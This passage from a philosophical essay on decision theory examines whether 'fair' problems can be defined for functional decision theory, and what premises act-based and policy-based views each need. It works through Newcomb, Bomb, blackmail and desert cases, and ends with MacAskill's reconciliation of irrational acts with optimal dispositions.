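Greene excludes experiments whose rewards can't be specified without mentioning the agent's theory, such as one where a demon kills followers of CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly claim success for FDT only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that dilemma. They admit that they can't define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The rule mentions only actions, but the FDT agent is always punished, while others may not be. Schwarz adds that a causal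 decision theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of a box, which she cannot control. Any definition of fairness that counts Newcomb's problem as fair seems to rely on the logical sense of "could", or on judging more than the act.

### The premise each side needs

*The entangled dimensions of decision theory* treats two issues as separate, though not fully independent: how choices made before some evidence arrives relate to choices made after it, and what an agent supposes when she considers an action. Each side therefore needs a premise besides its sense of "could".

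Someone who judges single acts has to defend the claim that how an agent came to be in a situation does not affect what she should do there, except as evidence about the situation. Schwarz accepts this as a general rule and finds it intuitive. It is very plausible in Bomb and in the $1 blackmail case. In the desert case, the rule works against the traveller, who dies unless the driver expects her to break it. Binding herself in advance or acquiring the right kind of pride would help her, but she may have had no warning that she would need either.

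Someone who judges policies has to defend the claim that an agent should keep giving weight to possibilities her evidence has ruled out. Showing that the policy was best by her prior isn't enough, because she knew less when she held that prior. A causal decision theorist can agree that the agent would have wanted to be bound by the policy, but deny that this gives her a reason to set off a bomb she can see. If the prediction was made before the agent existed, reaching FDT's verdict also requires the premise that the prediction depends logically on her choice. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that one-boxing must be right once we assume that dependence, but a critic can accept that the predictor computed the same function and still deny that the agent should act on this kind of dependence.

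MacAskill's reconciliation depends on the premise that assessing the agent's disposition leaves open what she should do when the moment comes. If the predictor is fallible, she might be disposed to take the left box but, on the rare occasion when she sees a bomb, depart from that disposition and pay the $100. But if she would reliably do this, an accurate predictor would have foreseen it, and she would never have had the disposition. Anyone who really has it takes the left box even when she sees the bomb, and burns. MacAskill can consistently call the agent's act irrational and her disposition the best one to have, but she can't both have that disposition and avoid the act.
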